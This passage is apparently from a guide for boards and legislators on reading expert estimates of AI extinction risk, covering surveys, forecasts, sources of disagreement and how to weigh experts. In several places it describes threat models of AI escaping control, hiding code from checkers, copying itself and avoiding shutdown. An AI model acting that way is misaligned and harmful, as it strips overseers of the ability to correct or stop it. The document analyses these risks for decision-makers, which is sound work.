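AI Impacts' main question doesn't specify a time frame. Its 2023 survey also had a version that asked about the next 100 years, and a commenter in the discussion thread *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition* suggested that the different time frame explained part of the difference between the answers. For a pension trustee, a 10% risk spread over many centuries is very different from a 10% risk before her youngest members retire.

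Reporters also change deadlines by accident. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports this correctly in the body, but the summary at the top gives the same 10% for "this decade", which has only about four years left.

A board that plans to 2040 may want to convert an estimate for 2100. The simplest method assumes a constant yearly hazard, meaning that the chance of catastrophe is the same in every year that humanity reaches safely. If the risk over *n* years is *P*, the yearly hazard *h* satisfies

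(1 − *h*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 1 − *P*.

Two experts who both say "10%" may disagree widely if their estimates cover different periods. For a 10% risk over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100, the annual hazard *h* is 1 − 0.9<sup>1/74</sup>, or about 0.14%. At that rate, the risk over the 14 years to 2040 is 1 − 0.9<sup>14/74</sup>, or about 2%. Hubinger's 10% in ten years implies an annual hazard of about 1.05%, more than seven times as high. If that hazard continued, the risk by 2100 would be about 54%.

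The method can also reveal estimates that seem inconsistent. Hinton has spoken of a 10–20% risk within three decades, and NDTV now reports a 10% risk, potentially within one decade. If the yearly risk stayed constant, 10% over ten years would become 27% over thirty, which is above his earlier range. Either Hinton has become more worried, or he expects most of the danger early, or one of the reports is imprecise.

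Assuming a constant yearly hazard is reasonable for earthquakes but doubtful for AI, because the danger from AI depends on what the systems can do, and that changes quickly. Hubinger thinks current models pose little risk, so on his view the hazard this year is far below 1%. The hazard could rise steeply when much more capable systems arrive, and fall again if researchers learn to control them or governments restrict them.

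Some experts are also unsure whether advanced AI is dangerous at all. Suppose one of them thinks the first superhuman systems have a 10% chance of escaping control, and that there is hardly any risk if they don't. Nearly all of her risk falls in the few years around when those systems arrive. Her figure for 2040 could be close to zero or close to 10%, depending on when she expects them, and the conversion to 2% would be badly wrong either way.

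The forecasters' answers don't fit a constant yearly risk. Assuming rapid progress, LEAP's median expert gives 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, or about 0.2% a year until 2050 and 0.1% a year afterwards. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a median of 0.03% for extinction by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100, so they placed more than nine-tenths of the risk after 2050. A board that needs a figure for 2040 should ask the expert for one and use the conversion only as a rough check.

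### Conditional on what

Williams's 70% estimate applies only if there is no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. A legislator deciding whether to regulate can't use it as a forecast of what will happen. It would be more useful if Williams also estimated the risk with the regulation the legislator is considering.

The Delphi study asked specialists to estimate risks under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", they gave AI systems with dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. If organisations and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks, the figure fell to 12%. For AI systems that pursue goals of their own, the estimate fell by about 8 points to 9%. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of those efforts short, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. The drops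 therefore show that the specialists think precautions can help, but not how much any particular law would reduce the risk.

A forecast date can also depend on the assumption that the event will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert in LEAP's eighth wave gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The institute defined this as AI that beats top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at a comparable cost. The median date, assuming most panellists do agree before 2100, was 2050. That date leaves out the 20% chance that they don't, so someone who held both median views would give about a 40% chance by 2050, not 50%, and would reach 50% only in the late 2050s.

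LEAP's catastrophe figures depend on how fast AI improves by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Combining the 2% and 10% medians into one risk for 2100 requires knowing how likely each scenario is. An earlier LEAP wave seemed to provide those probabilities. The institute initially reported that experts gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance.

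In November 2025 a reader of the report noticed that the institute had asked the experts to predict what share of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, pick each scenario as the closest to reality, which is different from asking how likely each scenario is. An expert who is almost certain that the world will end up nearest a middle scenario might still expect 23% of the panellists to choose the rapid one. Similarly, a pollster who predicts that a candidate will win 55% of the vote might think she is almost certain to win.

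The institute accepted the criticism and corrected its account. It now reports that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. This answer can't provide the missing weights, so multiplying 10% by 23% doesn't give a valid risk estimate. If the risk in the middle scenario lies between the other two, the combined figure should be between 2% and 10%. The specialists who ran the survey misreported this answer themselves, so a board's staff should read the exact question before they quote a number.

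### Who was asked, and who answered

People who work on AI risk tend to give higher estimates. Before a 2026 summit on existential risk, 59 attendees gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. They have probably thought about the subject more than most AI researchers, but someone who considers the danger negligible is unlikely to make a career of studying it. A board could reasonably treat their estimate as informed but not typical.

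Even when a survey invites the right people, those who answer may not be typical of the group. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses for its latest survey and received 2,052 responses, about 10%. It kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The response rate in 2023 was 15%, and a reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may never have opened the questionnaire, which would make the risk estimate too high. The estimate could also be too low. AI Impacts thinks its latest survey includes too few people from frontier developers, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it uses to find participants. The highest individual estimates in the table above come from current or former employees of such companies.

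Saeri and colleagues recruited specialists through their own database, nominations by colleagues, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Of the 826 people they invited directly or through nominations, 163 (20%) completed the survey. They warn that volunteers may be more concerned than other experts. Specialists also rated only the risks in their own fields, where they may be especially alert to danger.

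Palisade's interviews are the least representative, as Palisade admits. It approached people through its own contacts, and those with something to say were more likely to agree. It had released 12 of its 22 interviews when Smartmania reported on them. The interviews are good evidence that some people with inside knowledge are very worried, but they can't show how common that worry is.

### Mean, median and spread

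The median is the middle answer when all the answers are in order, so at least half the respondents are at or below it. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of respondents, and a few very high answers can raise it a lot. If five experts say 1%, 2%, 10%, 20% and 60%, the median is 10% and the mean is 18.6%, close to AI Impacts' pair of figures. A speaker can accurately quote either figure, choosing the mean to alarm a committee or the median to reassure it. The Delphi study reports means and LEAP reports medians, which is another reason not to compare their figures directly.

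Between 2023 and 2024 the median answer to AI Impacts' question doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. As in the Harvard survey, a few people may account for much of the jump in the median, because people tend to answer in round numbers. Across three versions of the question in the latest survey, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%. If a few dozen of the 1,489 who answered had said 5% instead, the median would have been below 10%. The rise in the mean is probably a better guide to how far opinion moved, although different people answered each time.

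A briefing that gives only a median leaves out how widely the experts' answers varied. In the latest AI Impacts survey, nearly half of the researchers put the risk below 10%, and 26% put it at 25% or more. The tournament's AI experts gave answers from about one in a thousand to near certainty, with a couple far lower. The superforecasters' answers differed by many powers of ten, but much of that variation has no practical importance. The difference between one in a million and one in a billion hardly matters to a legislator, but the difference between 1% and 25% could decide her vote.

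Readers can also mistake a confidence interval for the spread of the experts' estimates. Saeri and colleagues give a range of 16.9% to 26.4% next to the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. This range indicates how much the average might have changed with a different sample of similar specialists. The specialists disagreed far more than that, and they disagreed most about how likely the catastrophic outcomes were.

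A narrow spread isn't always reassuring either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models from 33 developers answered AI Impacts' question. Their median was 10%, the same as among human researchers in the latest survey, and their answers were much closer together. But the models were trained on largely overlapping text, which may well include earlier surveys and news about them. Their answers are therefore far from independent, and a board shouldn't count their agreement as confirmation.

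### What surveys can and cannot establish

Surveys can establish the range of informed opinion among the people who answer. A director would be wrong to claim either that no serious researcher worries about extinction or that researchers expect it. Surveys can also correct the impression that a few quotable people speak for the field. When AI Impacts asked which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, the AI researchers whose median risk estimate was 10% split almost evenly, with 34% choosing a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one.

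Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This is compatible with a median risk estimate of 10%, because a researcher may believe there is a one-in-ten chance of disaster and still worry more about disinformation. A sceptic who quotes the 3% as a probability is misreading it, since it is the share of researchers who ranked existential risk first among their concerns.

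No survey can establish the true probability. Asking more people measures average opinion more precisely, but if they all share a mistaken assumption, surveying 10,000 of them instead of 100 won't correct the error. Building AI systems also takes different skills from forecasting their effects on society. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, makes a stronger objection in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. She says that scientific claims must be open to proof or disproof, and that these predictions are not. Her objection is strongest against estimates such as Irving's, which have no deadline or intermediate steps. It is weaker against LEAP, because some of its questions, such as whether a government will restrict the release of an AI system by 2030, will have clear answers soon.

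The answers also depend on how a question is worded more than settled beliefs should. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. The gap in the 2023 survey was larger, about 69 years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The two questions aren't identical, but AI Impacts can't fully explain why the answers are so far apart. Members of the public who took part in research connected to the tournament gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 when they answered in percentages. When they answered in odds, after seeing examples of very rare events, the median fell below one in a million.

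A board should therefore not set a budget or a policy that would be right at a 10% risk and wrong at 5%, because a difference of that size can come from the wording of the question or from who happened to reply. The gap between the tournament's 0.38% and Irving's 50% is probably too large to explain this way. Part of it comes from four years of progress in AI and from the lack of a deadline in Irving's estimate, but much of it probably reflects real disagreement about what advanced AI will do.

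## Finding what the experts disagree about

Suppose two experts mean the same outcome and the same deadline, but one puts the risk at 1% and the other at 20%. They disagree, but the figures don't show what about. The first may expect AI to improve more slowly, or may think that people could easily stop a dangerous system. A non-specialist can't answer such questions from her own knowledge, but she can often find out which ones divide the experts. She then knows whether to ask for a test, wait for events or make a choice of her own.

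### Five kinds of disagreement

An argument consists of a conclusion and the premises that support it. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) sort premises into five kinds. Definitions state what a word covers, factual premises describe the present or past, and forecasts describe the future. Causal premises link a cause to an effect, and evaluative premises state that something is good or bad.

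| Kind | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Is it an existential catastrophe if people live on under the permanent control of AI? | Agreeing on one meaning, or giving a separate answer for each |
| Present fact | Does a current chatbot help someone make a biological weapon more than a search engine does? | Tests and data, repeated for each new model |
| Forecast | Will AI improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up? | Time, and meanwhile the experts' record on nearer forecasts |
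| Cause | Could well-behaved AI systems stop one that had gone rogue? | Experiments and similar cases, though nobody can safely test the worst case |
| Value | How much risk to everyone is worth taking for faster medical progress? | Negotiation or a vote; evidence can only clarify the choice |

A director can sort a claim by asking what she would have to see before she accepted it. If no observation would help her decide, the claim is probably a definition or a value judgement. Many sentences combine several kinds of claim. "Regulation would make us lose our lead" contains a causal claim about regulation, a factual claim that there is a lead, and an unstated judgement that the lead is worth keeping.

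Koçak and colleagues compare what Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio have said about jobs. Both expected AI to eliminate some jobs, but they disagreed about whether the gains would spread widely and whether displaced workers would recover without new policies. Research on earlier automation could inform these causal questions. Altman and Dalio also disagreed about whether a change that benefits people on average calls for urgent action to help those it harms. Research on wages can't settle that question, so a legislature would have to decide it for itself.

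### LeCun against Yampolskiy

The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy hold nearly opposite views on AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives Yampolskiy's P(doom) as 99% and LeCun's as effectively zero. Both have explained their reasons in long interviews on the Lex Fridman Podcast.

LeCun argues that superintelligence will emerge gradually, with engineers building systems as smart as a cat, then smarter ones, and adding guardrails at each stage. He expects many groups to build AI at the same time, so people can use good systems against rogue ones. He also points out that countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs throughout history.

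Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that control would require extremely complex software to run without a bug for at least a hundred years, while the system keeps learning and changing itself. The system could also store parts of its code where anyone checking it couldn't reach them. And there would be no chance to try again after an existential mistake, as there is after a security breach.

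Koçak and colleagues found seven points where these arguments clash and traced them to three root disagreements, which would remain even if the two men settled all the others. The first is a forecast about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace. Four of the other clashes depend on it, including whether guardrails can be reliable and whether better systems are also safer. The second root disagreement is causal and concerns whether good AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable. The third is whether the history of countermeasures applies to a risk that allows no second chance. None of the three is about values, because both men consider extinction unacceptable.

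A reader could reasonably classify this dispute a little differently. Koçak and colleagues call the question about history factual, but more historical evidence wouldn't settle whether AI resembles the earlier technologies. Yampolskiy's "no second chance" is also close to a definition of existential risk, so LeCun could accept it and still expect people to catch a failure long before it became existential.

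The two men may also be answering different questions. Yampolskiy denies that anyone can guarantee permanent safety, while LeCun claims that the risks are manageable. A risk can be impossible to rule out and still be small. A committee that heard both should ask each for the probability that people lose control of AI by a given year, since an argument about guarantees doesn't provide one.

### The podcast study

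Koçak and colleagues did the same for thousands of pairs of arguments in a study first released in December 2025 and revised in September 2026. They used language models to summarise each guest's views on the risks and effects of AI in all but two of the podcast's first 493 episodes, which ran from April 2018 to March 2026. The models then extracted conclusions and premises from the summaries, including premises that a guest relied on without stating. DeepSeek and Claude each did the main steps separately, and GPT-4.1 compared their answers and made the final decision. This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, typically with four to seven premises each.

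On existential risk, 87 conclusions were optimistic and 106 were pessimistic. The researchers paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, except where both came from the same person. The models classified 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs (82%) as incompatible, meaning that one speaker could not hold both conclusions at once. For nearly all of the incompatible pairs, the models also identified which premises clashed and which clashes were roots.

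| Kind | Share of root disagreements on existential risk | Share of all premises in those arguments | Share of root disagreements on jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 40.1% | 28.6% | 37.8% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% | 47.8% |
| Present or past fact | 19.0% | 38.6% | 7.5% |
| Value | 11.1% | 16.6% | 6.7% |
| Definition (remainder) | About 4% | About 5% | Under 1% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements on existential risk are about causes or forecasts. This combined share is more informative than the ranking of causes above forecasts, because the ranking depends on how the researchers defined their categories. An earlier version of *Why They Disagree* had no separate category for forecasts. If facts and forecasts were combined, they would make up 44.7% of the root disagreements, more than causes.

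Guests disputed facts only half as often as one would expect from the number of facts they cited. This may be partly because speakers choose background facts nobody would contest, such as Yampolskiy's premise that perpetual motion is impossible. Still, 19% of the roots were disputes about facts, so whoever writes a briefing needs to check the facts that each expert's case depends on.

The small share of disagreements about values is easy to over-interpret. Hardly anyone thinks extinction would be acceptable, so people debating whether it will happen are unlikely to disagree much about values. Values would matter much more in a debate about whether to delay a useful technology and who would lose out. When the topic was AI companions and human relationships, values made up about a third of the disagreements, although the sample was small. Guests also left 42.5% of their value premises unstated,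 a higher share than for any other type of premise, so the models had to infer them.

Some disputes fit none of the five kinds well. Marc Andreessen, a technology investor, shares Khlaaf's objection that predictions of AI catastrophe can't be tested, and he dismissed them on the podcast as speculation. His disagreement with people such as Eliezer Yudkowsky is partly about what counts as good evidence. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme has no separate category for such disputes. A director should add one herself, because two experts who accept different kinds of evidence can read the same test result and change their views in different directions.

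Two doctoral students identified the arguments in 30 summaries themselves, then checked the ones the models had extracted. In November 2025, 11 of 109 arguments only partly satisfied at least one student. After the researchers improved the system, both students accepted 196 of 200 arguments without reservation in June 2026, and neither found anything invented. But they reviewed the same 30 summaries both times, so the models may have done less well on others. Language models had also written the summaries, so the students could not detect anything from an interview that its summary had left out.

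The students reviewed only the extraction. The percentages in the table depend on later steps, in which the models judged whether conclusions were incompatible, classified each disagreement by type and identified which disagreements were roots. Koçak and colleagues report how often the models agreed at each stage, but models can agree on a wrong answer.

The podcast is also an odd sample of expert opinion, because one host chose all the guests, and they include investors and entrepreneurs as well as researchers. Paired conversations can be years apart. Dalio appeared in episode 54 and Altman in episode 367, so they were talking about very different technology. Because each conclusion appears in many pairs, a few unusual arguments can affect thousands of comparisons. The study's margins of error account for this repetition, but no statistical correction can make up for guests the host never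 invited. The study is decent evidence that public arguments about extinction are mostly about causes and forecasts, but much weaker evidence that the exact shares would hold among AI researchers in general.

### An eight-week attempt to settle the dispute

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find the sources of their dispute and ways to test it. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023, as a follow-up to its 2022 tournament. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the 22 participants. Eleven were sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and nine of those were superforecasters. The other 11 were AI safety researchers and generalists with knowledge of AI, whom the organisers expected to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded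 the project, suggested some of this second group.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum and met in pairs by video every two weeks. In these meetings, each had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics also read a series of essays on why this century may be decisive for AI, and most attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk.

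By the end, the sceptics' median estimate had moved from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned group lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of those six said they did so because of the policy response to AI, not because of the sceptics' arguments. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to pay attention.

Misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle. In a final survey, members of each group listed the other side's best arguments, and their lists largely matched what the other side had written, though some participants still complained that their opponents had misunderstood them. Experts in other fields don't often convert each other either. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such projects reported that beliefs had changed, 24%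 reported no change, and about 41% gave answers too complicated to classify.

The definition of catastrophe explains some of the gap. Only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years counted, so a permanent AI takeover that left billions of people alive would not have qualified. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* wrote that he thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the medians were 1% for sceptics and 32% for the concerned group. The concerned group's median was therefore 32 times the sceptics', compared with more than 160 times under the narrower definition, but the gap in percentage points was wider.

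The groups' estimates were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a broader set of harms: extinction, the loss of half the population, or human well-being falling below 4 out of 10. The median was 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. Because the period and the outcomes both changed, we can't tell how much each change contributed. Timing is clearly part of the disagreement, though. Both groups gave powerful AI about a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, but when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

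Most of the sceptics did not think AI was harmless, though a legislator might assume so from the label. One of them said that sceptics would consider even a 1% risk high. They doubted that AI would soon surpass humans at everything, that it would develop goals leading to extinction, and that even a very capable system could easily kill everyone. They also expected society to respond better to the danger than the other group did. The two groups' similar thousand-year forecasts don't show that either is right, because most evidence about forecasting accuracy covers two years or less.

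Rosenberg and colleagues also found differences that went beyond AI. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while concerned participants were more likely to start from the extinctions that followed when humans, a more intelligent species, reached new continents. Concerned participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which sceptics distrusted as a way of forecasting. This is again a dispute about what counts as evidence. Koçak and colleagues cite the project as independent support for their finding that values matter little. It gives some support, but participants spent much of the time looking for forecasting questions, which are a poor way to uncover a difference in values.

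### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

Many people who worry about AI suspect that sceptics haven't studied the arguments. In a survey of 111 AI experts, Field found that those less familiar with the ideas behind these arguments tended to worry less. He had emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from a leading conference. About two-thirds of the participants were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

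Their beliefs formed two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and can always be switched off. Others saw it as an agent that would try to preserve itself once it became advanced enough. Koçak and colleagues found a similar division on the podcast, between guests who think makers can anticipate how their designs will behave and guests who expect behaviour that nobody designed.

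Only 21% of Field's respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. It means that systems with very different goals tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. (Field's abstract wrongly describes the 21% as the share who had heard of it.) People who knew the term better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Field found a larger gap for "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Of the 23% of experts who knew that concept well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

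Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research. But the causation could easily run the other way, because people already worried about AI have more reason to read about it. The sample could also produce the pattern. Most of the safety researchers came from an AI safety fellowship, so they were already familiar with the concepts and concerned about the risk when Field recruited them.

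His percentages show how much this could matter. Suppose that 9 of 100 experts are safety researchers, all of whom know scalable oversight well and none of whom thinks we can always turn AI off. Another 14 experts know the concept, and 77 don't. If knowing it makes no difference to those 91, and 35 of them agree with the statement, to match Field's overall figure of 35%, then about 5 of the 14 would agree. Roughly 23% of everyone who knows the concept would therefore agree, compared with 38% of everyone else. This gap of 15 percentage points is more than half of the 26 that Field found, even though learning the concept changed nobody's mind. The 15% in his actual result also represents only about four people, so chance could account for some of the rest.

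Two experiments address the question more directly. Field randomly assigned his respondents to read one of four short texts. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that did not mention existential risk. The warnings had no statistically significant effect on their beliefs. But a few minutes of reading is a weak test, because people might need much longer to absorb an unfamiliar idea. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had much longer and learned to explain the case for concern, yet their final estimate was still 0.12%. They were mostly superforecasters, so AI researchers might respond differently. Still, the two results together make it hard to believe that unfamiliarity explains most of the disagreement. A director can still ask a sceptical expert to explain the best argument for concern, and a concerned expert to explain the best argument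 against it.

### Finding the questions that matter most

A crux is a question whose answer would considerably change someone's view of the main question. Experts can name dozens of candidates, so it helps to calculate how far each answer would be likely to move an estimate. An observer needs four numbers: her present estimate *s*, the chance *p* that the crux proves true, and the estimates *a* and *b* that she would hold if it proved true or false. The expected movement is

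*p* × |*a* − *s*| + (1 − *p*) × |*b* − *s*|.

Suppose she puts the risk at 5% and gives the crux a 30% chance of proving true. Her estimate would rise 7 percentage points to 12% if it did, and fall 3 points to 2% if it didn't. The average size of the change is therefore 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 3 = 4.2 points. For a question that would move her estimate by only 0.5 points either way, the average is 0.5, however much attention the question gets in the news. She should spend her research budget on the crux unless it costs more than eight times as much to investigate.

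Readers can use the same numbers to check whether her views are consistent. Her two possible future estimates, weighted by their chances, should average to her present one: 0.3 × 12% + 0.7 × 2% = 5%. If she said her estimate would rise to 12% on bad news but stay at 5% otherwise, the average would be 7.1%, and at least one of her figures would have to change. An expert whose estimate would rise on bad news must therefore lower it at least slightly if that news doesn't come.

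A shocking event can be a poor crux if it is very unlikely. Suppose something with a 1% chance of happening would raise her estimate from 5% to 50%. The expected movement is only about 0.9 percentage points. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events red flags. They may be worth naming in advance as tripwires that trigger a review, but she will usually learn very little from them.

In the adversarial collaboration, the organisers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them questions about whether an event would happen by 2030. Participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour each on four. They estimated how likely each event was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it occurred. The organisers scored each question on how much the answer should change one person's estimate and on how much it should narrow the gap between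 two people's estimates. Both scores weight a change by its probability, as the calculation above does, but the exact formula differs.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Knowing the answer should narrow the gap for a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%. The reduction is small partly because a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever moving to 1% or higher. The forecasts date from the spring of 2023, and AI has improved a lot since then, so the participants might rate the same questions differently now.

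The two groups also cared about different cruxes. Sceptics would respond most to lethal new technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power, while the concerned group cared more about progress in making AI follow human intentions. Economic growth and many measures of AI capability were weak cruxes, though people often discuss them. Whether their own peers would change their minds was a strong crux for both groups. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because a change among trusted peers would signal surprising new information, but it could also be conformity.

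A crux is much less useful if people can argue about whether it has happened. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked what "avoiding shutdown" meant. The phrase might cover a system that rents space from several cloud companies and restarts its own copies, or only one that breaks into secure private computers, which is far harder. Participants may have interpreted it according to their existing views, with the concerned group imagining a system that defies governments and the sceptics imagining a technicality. A board should settle the wording with both experts before anyone knows the result.

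Interviews seem to produce better cruxes than popular forecasting questions do. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked 24 people, mostly experts on AI and existential risk, which plausible events would change their estimate of extinction, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then judged a selection of these along with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, the ones from the interviews were about nine times as informative on average. A well-known bet on whether a computer will pass the Turing test scored 0.27% of the maximum possible, while a question about AI systems depriving large numbers of people of money, movement or votes scored 3.55%. Quick guesses from eight people are weak evidence for the exact ratio, but a director can easily copy the method by asking her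 own experts what would change their minds.

She may also learn more from a good crux than the experts do. The 5% figure is how much one answer would narrow the gap between people with firm, opposing views. An undecided director whose own estimate is 5% could move in either direction, so a finding that barely affects either expert could still change her estimate considerably.

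## Deciding how much weight each expert deserves

Finding a crux doesn't settle it. Two experts may agree that everything depends on whether a developer would notice that a model is dangerous before releasing it, and still give opposite answers. A director who can't check either answer has to decide how far to trust each expert. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes five kinds of evidence she could use:

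1. the arguments each expert gives, and how each answers the other's
2. whether other experts agree
3. credentials, and what other specialists think of each expert's competence
4. interests and biases
5. track record

His case for the list is philosophical, with examples from courts, medicine and astronomy. He didn't test whether people who use it choose better experts.

### Which field the question belongs to

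"AI expert" covers people with very different skills, and someone can be outstanding at one of them and a novice at the others.

| Question | Relevant skill | Who might know |
|---|---|---|
| Would this model hide dangerous behaviour during a test? | Building and testing models | A researcher who has run such tests |
| How capable will models be in 2030? | Forecasting | Someone with scored forecasts of AI progress |
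| Could a thief copy the model, or the model get out of its developer's computers? | Security | Someone who attacks or defends large computer systems |
| Would a regulator act on a bad test result? | Institutional analysis | A former inspector, or a scholar who studies how inspections fail |

Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when an expert judges a question outside her own field. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that trespassers are usually far less reliable than the field's own experts. During the COVID pandemic, for example, someone who understood how viruses evolve was typically not competent to judge whether a lockdown did more good than harm.

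A single P(doom) estimate draws on every row of the table, so almost anyone who states one is trespassing on some field outside their expertise. A committee can reduce the problem by asking each witness to break the estimate into parts, then deciding how much weight to give the witness on each part. The boundaries between fields are sometimes unclear. Levy points out that a physicist who comments on the climate may or may not be trespassing, because climate science needs physicists.

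### Arguments and answers to rivals

Goldman separates the claims in an expert's argument that a layperson can check from those that only specialists can. Much of the AI dispute is about claims of the second kind, such as whether researchers can tell a network's goals from its internal activity. He suggests that a layperson can still watch how the experts respond to each other. If one expert rebuts every point her rival makes, and the rival never rebuts hers, she probably knows more about the subject, even if the listener can't tell whether the rebuttals are sound. He trusts quick, smooth answers much less, because someone well coached can give them without knowing much.

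Grundmann, in a later chapter also called *Experts*, concludes that skill in debate deserves no substantial weight. The chapter describes a German television debate in January 2019 in which two professors argued about whether nitrogen oxides from diesel cars do harm at levels near the legal limit. One of them, the lung specialist Dieter Köhler, had quick answers and an argument that sounded like common sense. He said that smokers inhale vastly more of the gas, so they would all die within months if small amounts were toxic. His opponent, an epidemiologist, replied awkwardly with figures and references to countless studies. Viewers didn't know whom to believe, and Köhler seemed slightly more convincing. Yet he had never done research on nitrogen oxides, whereas his opponent was still studying their toxic effects and had the overwhelming majority of scientists on his side.

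A board can reduce some of the influence of showmanship by sending both experts the same objections and asking for written replies a week later. A non-specialist can check whether an expert answered the objection or an easier one, whether her rival accepts her description of his view, and whether the studies she cites contain what she claims. Grundmann treats misrepresentation and selective evidence as reasons to trust someone less, but he doesn't think their absence shows expertise, since many honest people know nothing about the subject. In AI, this check will expose a bluffer more often than it helps a board choose between two serious researchers, and both sides in the adversarial collaboration would mostly have passed it.

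### How many others agree

Whether a second expert's agreement should change a listener's confidence depends on how that expert came to agree. Suppose a director thinks there is a 10% chance that the tests developers now use would miss a dangerous model. Two experts then say that the tests would miss one. Each expert is three times as likely to say this if it is true as if it is false, which is a likelihood ratio of 3.

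To update, she multiplies the odds by the ratio. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The first witness's ratio of 3 raises them to 3 to 9, or 25%. If the second witness reached his view independently, his ratio is also 3 and the odds become 9 to 9, or 50%. If he copied the first, he would have said the same thing whether or not the claim was true, so his ratio is 1 and she should stay at 25%.

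Goldman gives the general rule. For witnesses *X* and *Y* who both assert a claim *H*, the combined ratio is

[P(*X* | *H*) / P(*X* | not *H*)] × [P(*Y* | *X*, *H*) / P(*Y* | *X*, not *H*)].

The second bracket is the ratio of how likely *Y* is to agree with *X* when *X* is right to how likely he is to agree when *X* is wrong. This ratio can equal 1 even if *Y* doesn't always copy *X*. If *Y* agrees with *X* 80% of the time whether *X* is right or wrong, his agreement adds no evidence. If he agrees 80% of the time when *X* is right but only 60% when *X* is wrong, the ratio is 4/3, and the director's estimate rises from 25% to about 31%.

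Two experts can also be dependent without having met. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines one person who judges the sex of chickens by their head movements and millions who judge it by their strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If the one person says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, an onlooker should consider the two answers about equally likely. The millions all use the same method, so anyone who has heard one of them can predict what the rest will say. Barnett proposes as a general test that agreement a listener could have predicted with certainty is worth no more than one opinion.

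The example applies to both sides of the AI dispute. A thousand people who expect catastrophe because they accept the same argument about power-seeking machines provide little more evidence than one such person. The same is true of a thousand who expect no catastrophe because earlier technologies didn't end the world. A briefing should therefore count separate lines of evidence instead of people. But real people misapply arguments and notice flaws in them, so a thousand critical readers still provide somewhat more evidence than one.

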